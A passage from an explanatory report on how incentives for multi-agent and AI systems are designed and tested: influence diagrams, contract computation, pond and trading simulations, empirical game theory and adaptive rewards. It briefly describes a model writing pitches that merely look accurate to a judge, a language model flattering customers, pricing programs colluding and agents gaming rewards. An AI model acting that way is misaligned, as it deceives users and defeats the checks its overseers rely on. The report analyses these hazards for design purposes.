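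Rewarding accuracy, the obvious remedy, requires someone to judge it. The diagram therefore needs a new circle for the judge's verdict, with arrows from accuracy to the verdict and from the verdict to the reward. The judge reads the pitch, so another arrow runs directly from the pitch to the verdict. This creates a path from the pitch to the reward that bypasses accuracy, and the model could have an incentive to write pitches that merely look accurate to the judge.

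In the multi-agent form, every decision and reward belongs to a particular agent. The purchase becomes the customer's decision, and the customer gets their own reward diamond, with arrows from the purchase and the facts. The path from the pitch to the model's reward now runs through the customer's decision, so it matters only if the customer pays attention to pitches. A customer who has learned that pitches are unreliable may ignore them. Identifying the incentives therefore requires either assuming something about the customer's policy or calculating the equilibria, of which there may be several.

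The diagram's main attraction is that a designer can draw it without knowing any payoffs. But they must already know which variables matter, what directly affects what, what each agent can observe and what it gets rewarded for. A path shows only that an incentive is possible, since the effects along it may be too weak to matter or may cancel out. The absence of a path rules the incentive out, but only if the designer hasn't left out an arrow by mistake. In the AI Economist, a diagram without an arrow from the most skilled builder's purchases to the low earners' incomes would not have shown how a tax on high incomes also hurt the poor.

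The method also assumes that agents do what is best for them. A language model that flatters customers out of habit influences their beliefs whether or not it has an incentive to.

### Can a computer design the incentive?

If the designer can write down the whole game, a computer could in principle check an incentive or find one. Hyland's doctoral thesis, *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), studies how hard these tasks are.

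In Hyland's simplest model, each agent controls some yes-or-no variables and has a goal, written as a logical formula. The agent prefers any outcome that meets its goal to any that doesn't, and otherwise prefers lower costs. A principal can observe only some of the variables and offers a contract that sets payments based on those. Hyland asks whether any contract lets the principal verify that its objective holds in at least one equilibrium, and whether any lets it verify that the objective holds in every equilibrium.

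The stag hunt shows why the two questions need separate answers. If the objective is for both hunters to hunt stag, the stag equilibrium meets it without a contract, but the hare equilibrium doesn't. A fine of more than 3 for hunting hare would remove the hare equilibrium, because hunting stag alone, which earns nothing, would then be better than hunting hare. Neither hunter would pay the fine in the stag equilibrium that remains.

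Hyland's agents are less flexible than these hunters because they won't give up a goal to avoid a fine. If catching a hare were a hunter's goal, no fine could make it hunt the stag instead. Part of the analysis is therefore to sort equilibria by whether a contract can remove them.

Other chapters cover games that never end, with goals such as "this will eventually happen" or "this will always be true". The principal can set taxes once at the start or let them depend on what has happened so far. Another model has no principal, and agents offer each other energy before the game begins. In one chapter, Hyland also drops the strict priority of goals over costs and shows that existing software methods for checking logical properties of systems can then both check incentives and find them.

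The computation required grows very quickly. Thirty yes-or-no variables have more than a billion combinations. With two agents, three observable variables and five possible payments, there are 5<sup>16</sup> contracts, or about 153 billion, before the search for equilibria begins. Good algorithms skip most of these contracts, but can still leave too many to check. For goals about what happens over time, even deciding whether one player can force an outcome against another can take time that grows like 2 to the power of 2<sup>*n*</sup>, where *n* is the length of the goal's formula. That is about 4 billion steps when *n* is 5 and 18 billion billion when it is 6. Hyland concludes that the computation would be prohibitive for any reasonably large system, which limits these methods mainly to small, self-contained problems. IQ-Flow avoids the search by learning payments from recorded play, but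 it can't provide the same kind of proof.

These results also assume perfectly rational agents. In the second half of the thesis, Hyland models agents that weigh reward against the mental effort of departing from their habits and beliefs. In one of these models, a principal changes an agent's choice by drawing its attention to some features of the options, without changing any payment or anything the agent believes or values. An analysis of payments alone would miss this influence.

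## How far can simulation and gradual release reveal side effects?

Checking an incentive by logic requires a complete description of the game, including every agent's goals, but a simulation can work from an incomplete one. The designer writes a program in which agents act and the environment responds, runs it with and without the incentive, and compares the results.

### A simulation test, step by step

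The following example and its numbers are invented. Five agents fish in a pond that can hold 100 fish. Each agent eats four fish a season and has no use for more. After each season's catch, the remaining fish increase by a fixed percentage, up to 100. To encourage agents to help neighbours who have a bad season, the designer adds a small reward of 0.1 for each fish an agent gives away.

Before running anything, the designer writes down the side effects they expect. Agents might catch extra fish just to give them away. Two agents might pass the same fish back and forth and collect the reward each time. Some might stop fishing and live on gifts. If a side effect that isn't on the list turns up later, the designer has probably misunderstood the agents or the pond.

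Take the extra fishing. Suppose an agent that responds to the reward catches eight fish, eats four and gives away four, while an agent that ignores it catches four as before. The designer varies the environment and the agents separately, because changing both at once would hide which of them mattered. Starting from a full pond, the arithmetic gives:

| Growth of remaining fish per season | Nobody responds | One responds | Three respond | All five respond |
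|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Pond survives | Empty in season 13 | Empty in season 5 | Empty in season 4 |
| 50% | Pond survives | Pond survives | Pond survives | Empty in season 5 |
| 100% | Pond survives | Pond survives | Pond survives | Pond survives |

A designer who tested only the fast-growing pond would find no harm. In the slow-growing pond, one responsive agent is enough to destroy the stock, but a test that stopped after ten seasons would not show this.

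The outcome also depends on what the unresponsive agents do. With 50% growth and four agents giving fish away, the pond is empty by season 7 if the fifth agent keeps fishing. The fish survive if the fifth agent gives up fishing and lives on gifts, which the designer might have listed as a harmful side effect.

The designer also has to record outcomes that the incentive doesn't mention. When all five agents respond, gifts rise from 0 to 20 a season and everyone still eats four fish, right up to the season when the pond fails. Only the stock shows the problem. For a version of the Harvest game in which agents can also knock each other out for a while, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, use four measures: total reward, equality, how late in a run agents are still earning, and the share of time for which nobody has knocked them out.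 They calculate equality as

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |R_i - R_j|}{2N\sum_i R_i}$$

where $R_i$ is agent $i$'s total reward and $N$ is the number of agents. Five agents with 20 each score 1. If one has 60 and the others 10 each, the group's total is still 100 but equality falls to 0.6.

The next step is to repeat the simulation from different starting conditions, pairing each run with one that differs only in having no reward. With 50% growth and three responsive agents, a pond that starts with 100 fish survives indefinitely, but one that starts with 95 is empty in season 12. The dividing line is 96 fish. Both ponds survive without the reward.

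Finally, the designer uses a search program to look for the worst case, or for the smallest change that causes a disaster. With three responsive agents and a full pond, it would find that reducing growth from 50% to 47% is enough to empty the pond eventually. The table doesn't show that this cell is so close to failing. But the search can find only what the simulation allows. Agents in this pond can't steal or sell fish, so the search can't reveal that the reward encourages theft.

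### What a simplified world can predict

The pond is far simpler than any real fishery, and its numbers can't be used as forecasts. Whether its lessons apply to real fisheries depends on which features of the model produce them. Barnes, Ghouri and Lewis, in *Explaining Evolutionary Agent-Based Models via Principled Simplification*, tested this by shrinking the river-crossing world to a single row of five cells. The river is at the left end, a stone is at the right end and the agent starts in the middle. It has to walk two cells right to collect the stone, then four cells left to build the bridge, which earns 10.

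They then added a penalty of 1 for every move. A designer might do this to discourage wandering, and building the bridge still scores 10 − 6 = 4. But an agent that fetches the stone and stops scores −2, and one that carries it almost to the river scores −5. The score falls with each step towards the solution until the bridge is built, while an agent that never moves scores 0. In the experiment, 92 of 100 evolutionary runs found the solution without the penalty, but only 10 did with it.

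The penalty had the same kind of effect in the original 19 by 19 world, where fewer runs reached the goal when moves were penalised. In both this world and the smaller one, an agent incurs many movement penalties before it receives any reward.

Other findings don't hold when the world's size changes. In the small world, generating agents at random solved the task in every run, even with the penalty, which is unsurprising with only 12 legal plans to choose from. That result would be a poor guide to a world where evolution has to set all the connections of a neural network. Barnes and colleagues conclude that predictions based on a problem's structure can carry over, while those based on its scale may not. By that standard, the pond is decent evidence that a reward for gifts can cause overfishing, but no evidence of how many seasons it would take.

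### Estimating the payoffs by simulation

Simulated agents do whatever their rules or training lead them to do, which may not be what self-interested agents would do once they understood the incentive. Empirical game-theoretic analysis addresses this by combining simulation with game theory. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys two decades of work on the method. The analyst chooses a few candidate strategies, simulates combinations of them several times each, and enters the average payoffs in a table. Solving the table for its Nash equilibria gives a prediction. To compare several sizes of an incentive, the analyst builds and solves a table for each. *Analyzing Incentives for Protocol Compliance in Complex Domains* (2013) recommends starting with the most obvious strategies and adding others in the light of the results.

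Noise in the averages is easier to deal with than strategies missing from the table. If every payoff in the table is within 0.1 of its true value, an agent at an apparent equilibrium can gain at most 0.2 by switching to another strategy in the table. Wellman and colleagues illustrate the problem of missing strategies with a two-player example that has four strategies. The first three earn 1, 2 and 3 whatever the other player does. The fourth earns 4 against itself or the first, 6 against the second and 8 against the third. An analyst who knows only the first strategy predicts that both players use it, and either could gain 3 by switching to the fourth. Adding the second strategy changes the prediction and raises the possible gain to 4, and adding the third raises it to 5. The predictions become less stable with each addition until the analyst includes the fourth strategy, which reduces the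 possible gain to zero.

A computer can help find missing strategies. In a widely used method called policy-space response oracles, the analyst uses reinforcement learning to train a new policy against a mixture of those already in the table, adds it to the table, and repeats the process. Wellman and colleagues report that researchers have not agreed on which mixture to train against. They also say that there is usually no strong theoretical link between the solution of a restricted table and that of the full game, so confidence has to come from experiments.

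### Could a storage charge stop early buying?

In the Trading Agent Competition, programs written by different research groups run rival computer manufacturers. In 2003, entrants noticed that components were cheapest on the first day, when suppliers had all their capacity free. Most programs came to place enormous orders before they had any information about demand. In one semi-final heat, every program did this, and on average they lost money.

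The organisers changed the rules for 2004 and added a charge for storing components. Early buying stayed high in the qualifying round, so they raised the charge fivefold. First-day orders were still 14% higher than in 2003, excluding games in which one program blocked the others' orders.

In *An Analysis of the 2004 Supply Chain Management Trading Agent Competition*, Kiekintveld, Vorobeychik and Wellman studied whether any charge would have worked. They ran copies of their own entry, Deep Maize, each with one of six settings for how much to order on the first day. The six copies in a game can combine these settings in 462 ways at each level of the charge. Over six months they ran 2,670 games, covering about a tenth of the combinations at five levels, and looked for combinations in which no copy could gain much by changing its setting.

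Higher charges did reduce early buying in these simulations, as the rule's designers expected, but not by enough. At the average charge used in the 2004 tournament, the simulations predicted that first-day orders would take between a third and a half of the suppliers' capacity for the entire game. The analysis therefore correctly predicted that the charge would fail, but it somewhat underestimated first-day orders, perhaps because the real entrants were not copies of Deep Maize.

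The researchers then looked for a charge that would bring first-day orders below about 22% of capacity. Extending the trend in a straight line suggested an annual charge of 320%. When they simulated this charge, orders still took 30% to 37% of capacity, and as a side effect the programs almost always lost money. A follow-up paper, *Empirical Mechanism Design* (Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman, 2006), concludes that no reasonable charge would likely have worked.

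A designer who had relied on the straight line would have chosen a charge that ruined the manufacturers without solving the problem. Simulating the charge directly avoided this mistake but required more games.

### Tests with unfamiliar partners

The tournament also included behaviour that the table left out. In the 2004 final, a program called FreeAgent asked suppliers for huge quantities of the cheaper components on the first day and then didn't buy them. This tied up the suppliers' capacity, so its rivals couldn't get those parts that day. FreeAgent did buy processors, the most expensive component, as most of its rivals did.

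Two rivals that ordered again the next day finished close behind FreeAgent. Deep Maize did not order again the next day, and it ended its games with an average of more than 12,000 unsold processors, partly because it lacked the parts to go with them. It lost an average of $5.1 million per game, while FreeAgent made $10.3 million. An analysis in which every agent is a copy of Deep Maize with a different order size could not have predicted any of these results.

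Deep Maize itself had introduced blocking in 2003, and later analysis found that a blocker could raise profits for the whole field by preventing everyone from over-ordering. The 2004 rule changes made that version of the tactic unprofitable, but FreeAgent's variant got around them.

Melting Pot, the collection of games DeepMind released in 2021, made unfamiliar partners a standard part of testing. Researchers train a group of agents in a game and then place some of them among agents they have never encountered. The trained agents are the majority in some tests and a small minority in others, where they have to fit in with how the rest behave. An agent that cooperates only with copies of itself, or only with partners it can exploit, will tend to do badly in at least some of these tests.

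Melting Pot's main score is the average reward of the agents under test. If an incentive leads them to earn more by harming other agents, the score goes up. A designer looking for side effects should also record what happens to those other agents.

Newer evidence suggests that a software update can also make an agent an unfamiliar partner to the others. *Same Method, Different Task* cites a 2026 study in which groups of more recent language models produced worse collective outcomes than older ones when agents put individual gain first. If this holds more widely, a test result could stop being valid when a company replaces the model behind its agents, even if the incentive stays the same.

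### Can language models stand in for people?

If the agents are people, a designer needs a simulation that responds to incentives as people do. Language models are attractive because they can play many different characters without anyone writing rules for each. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, acknowledge the appeal of simulated experiments that researchers can scale up and repeat when studies of people would be costly, slow or unethical. Language models could also help a designer think of possible reactions to an incentive.

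Li and Tao object that a convincing conversation is weak evidence of a realistic decision. Many different ways of deciding can produce the same plausible text, and small changes to a character's description or memory can change the outcome. They also criticise researchers for often presenting a few selected transcripts and saying little about how much results vary between runs.

Their other main objection is that a simulation consisting only of agents talking to each other has no institutions. Real incentives usually act through institutions, such as auditors, voting rules, prices and social media ranking systems. Suppose a government wants to know what would happen if it audited twice as many tax returns. If the simulation has no audits, the researcher can only tell the agents that audits have doubled. No agent is ever caught, so the result measures how the model responds to that statement.

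This is a position paper, so it does not measure how far such simulations go wrong. Researchers can also answer the objection about institutions by programming those institutions, as the Energy Society did with its energy costs and shutdowns.

Even then, agents may follow the description instead of the rules. The Claude agents described in the first section were part of a larger pilot in *Same Method, Different Task*, with 540 agents from three language model families. In groups of four, they drew materials from a shared stock for eight periods. In one version, each agent began with a reserve of 50, paid 20 each period, and was removed if its reserve ran out, so it had to draw an average of at least 13.75 per period to last all eight. Between 22% and 32% of these agents, depending on the model, went insolvent, although drawing more would have hurt no one. The researchers later asked all 540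 agents how much they would take at each level of restraint by the others. None answered as a free-rider would, whereas roughly 30% of people do in experiments.

The agents seem to have been acting out a story about conservation, but the absence of free-riders is much less surprising given that they had nothing to free-ride on. The researchers acknowledge that the environment contained no real commons dilemma, because one agent's choices never affected another's. The figure for people also comes from a different game, so the researchers treat the comparison as qualitative.

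The pilot also provides some evidence that real consequences affect how much agents plan to take. When others took little, Llama agents facing insolvency planned to take about 12 units less than Llama agents facing no consequences, and Amazon's Nova agents about 9 less. Both settled near the amount they needed to survive. Claude's plans didn't change. The pilot doesn't establish whether Llama and Nova were responding to the consequences or just to the extra arithmetic in the prompt.

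A proper test would offer the same payment to people and to simulated people in the same game, and compare how much each group's behaviour changed. The tournament comes close to this for software. The prediction was 33% to 50%, and the result was slightly higher. For people, the evidence from earlier sections is indirect. El and Zou's simulated audience predicted people's choices between sales pitches well, but nobody paid the audience to choose differently. In the AI Economist, people blocked each other in ways the simulated taxpayers had not.

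Even real people's answers to questions about hypothetical incentives can mislead. In the online surveys about a day-care fine, people expected to be late less often, but the real fine in Haifa made parents late more often. A model trained on what people write might well reproduce the survey answer. Or it might give the Haifa result because that result was in its training data, which would not show that it can predict the effect of the next fine. Comparisons between a model's predictions and human results are most convincing when the human results are not yet public.

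### Releasing an incentive gradually

A designer who can't predict a side effect may still catch it early by trying the incentive on a small scale and monitoring the results, and can then withdraw the incentive if something goes wrong.

A trial that offers the reward to only some members of a group can miss harm that appears when everyone is offered it. In the pond with 50% growth, offering the reward to one agent out of five does no harm, but offering it to all five empties the pond. A better trial would offer the reward to everyone in a few ponds and nobody in the others, as the Haifa experiment did with whole day-care centres. A small trial will still usually miss rare effects, for the reasons given earlier.

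Monitoring works only if the information arrives in time. Suppose all five agents respond to the reward. The stock at the start of each successive season is 100, 90, 75 and 52.5. If the designer cancels the reward and the agents go back to catching 20 fish between them, the pond recovers from any level above 60, but below 60 even that ordinary catch empties it.

Suppose the designer will cancel the reward when the count drops below 80. With an up-to-date count, this happens at the start of the third season, when there are 75 fish, and the pond recovers. If each count arrives a season late, the designer sees 90 then and carries on. A season later the count of 75 arrives and the designer cancels the reward, but by then only 52.5 fish are left, too few for the pond to recover. Cancelling at 95 would have saved the pond even with the late count, but with such a cautious threshold, an ordinary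 bad season will sometimes end a harmless trial.

If the agents keep catching eight fish each out of habit for one season after the reward stops, the pond falls to 52.5, just as it does with a late count. This is a realistic worry, since late pick-ups in Haifa stayed high after the fine ended, and one agent in the Escape Room kept going to the lever after the payments had stopped. An incentive is reversible only if the agents' behaviour changes back when it ends. A designer can test this by switching the incentive off during the trial, while the stakes are still low.

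Monitoring can detect irreversible harm but can't undo it. Gradual release is therefore best suited to effects that appear quickly and can be repaired, such as longer queues or prices that people complain about. Before a trial that could deplete a fish stock beyond recovery, the designer needs a limit that holds whatever the agents do, such as a cap on the catch.

### Incentives that adjust themselves

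An incentive can change automatically as conditions change. Koohy, Buermann and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Incentive Engineering in Citizen-Centric AI*, use the term adaptive incentive engineering for continuously adjusting incentives in response to feedback. The incentives can be payments, recognition or social benefits. Possible uses include setting prices for electric car charging and shared rides, where demand and supply vary through the day and a fixed incentive would often be too large or too small.

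They argue that such systems are rare in practice, partly because the theory relies on convenient assumptions about users. For example, a mechanism may reward people for stating their preferences honestly, but that helps little if they don't understand it and try to gain by misreporting.

Adaptive incentives also have side effects. Koohy and colleagues warn that a badly designed pricing rule for shared rides can raise fares steeply during a natural disaster, when people most need to travel. They also mention the risk of unintended collusion, like that between the pricing programs in Calvano and colleagues' study.

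Adjusting a reward can easily worsen the problem it is meant to fix, as the pond shows. Suppose the reward rises whenever gifts fall, to encourage sharing. As the fish run out, agents have fewer to give away, so the reward rises and they have even more reason to catch whatever is left. Agents that understood the rule could also withhold gifts for a season to push the reward up, much as Lucas's firms would delay buying equipment until a tax credit returned. Linking the reward to the fish stock would be safer, but how well that worked would depend on how quickly anyone could count the fish.

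Caftory and colleagues propose letting a computer learn the reward from judgements about the group as a whole. Their method, Multi-Agent Reward Prediction, starts by letting agents play complete episodes of Harvest. A chosen measure, such as total reward, ranks the episodes. A neural network then learns to assign a reward to each action so that the actions in the better episode add up to more. If the totals for two episodes $x$ and $y$ are $s_x$ and $s_y$, the network's estimate of the probability that $x$ is the better one is

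$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{s_x}}{e^{s_x} + e^{s_y}}$$

so totals of 3 and 2 give a probability of about 73%. The agents train on these predicted rewards, and the cycle repeats.

Agents trained by a popular algorithm called PPO always stripped the orchard and never recovered when given the ordinary reward for eating apples, but they learned to harvest sustainably when given the predicted rewards. In one version of the method, the network learned to assign less reward to picking an isolated apple than to picking one surrounded by other apples, without being given the rule for how apples regrow. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because an older algorithm did eventually learn restraint from the ordinary reward.

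When Caftory and colleagues ranked episodes by total reward alone, a side effect was that equality steadily declined in the version that learns from each agent's actions separately. Ranking episodes by total reward multiplied by equality fixed this, and they report no loss in total reward. They could fix it only because they were already measuring equality. An outcome that nobody measures can keep getting worse, just as it can under a reward that a person has written.

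The paper presents the method as a proof of concept, tested in one game with five similar agents and five runs per setting. It also points out that judging whole episodes makes it hard to identify a rare action that does a lot of damage.

The bigger obstacle to using the method after release is that it learns by comparing better outcomes with worse ones. In a simulation, agents can strip the orchard hundreds of times and start again with a full one. A real orchard or fish stock might not recover from the first bad outcome, so the method would have to learn in a simulation and would miss whatever the simulation leaves out.
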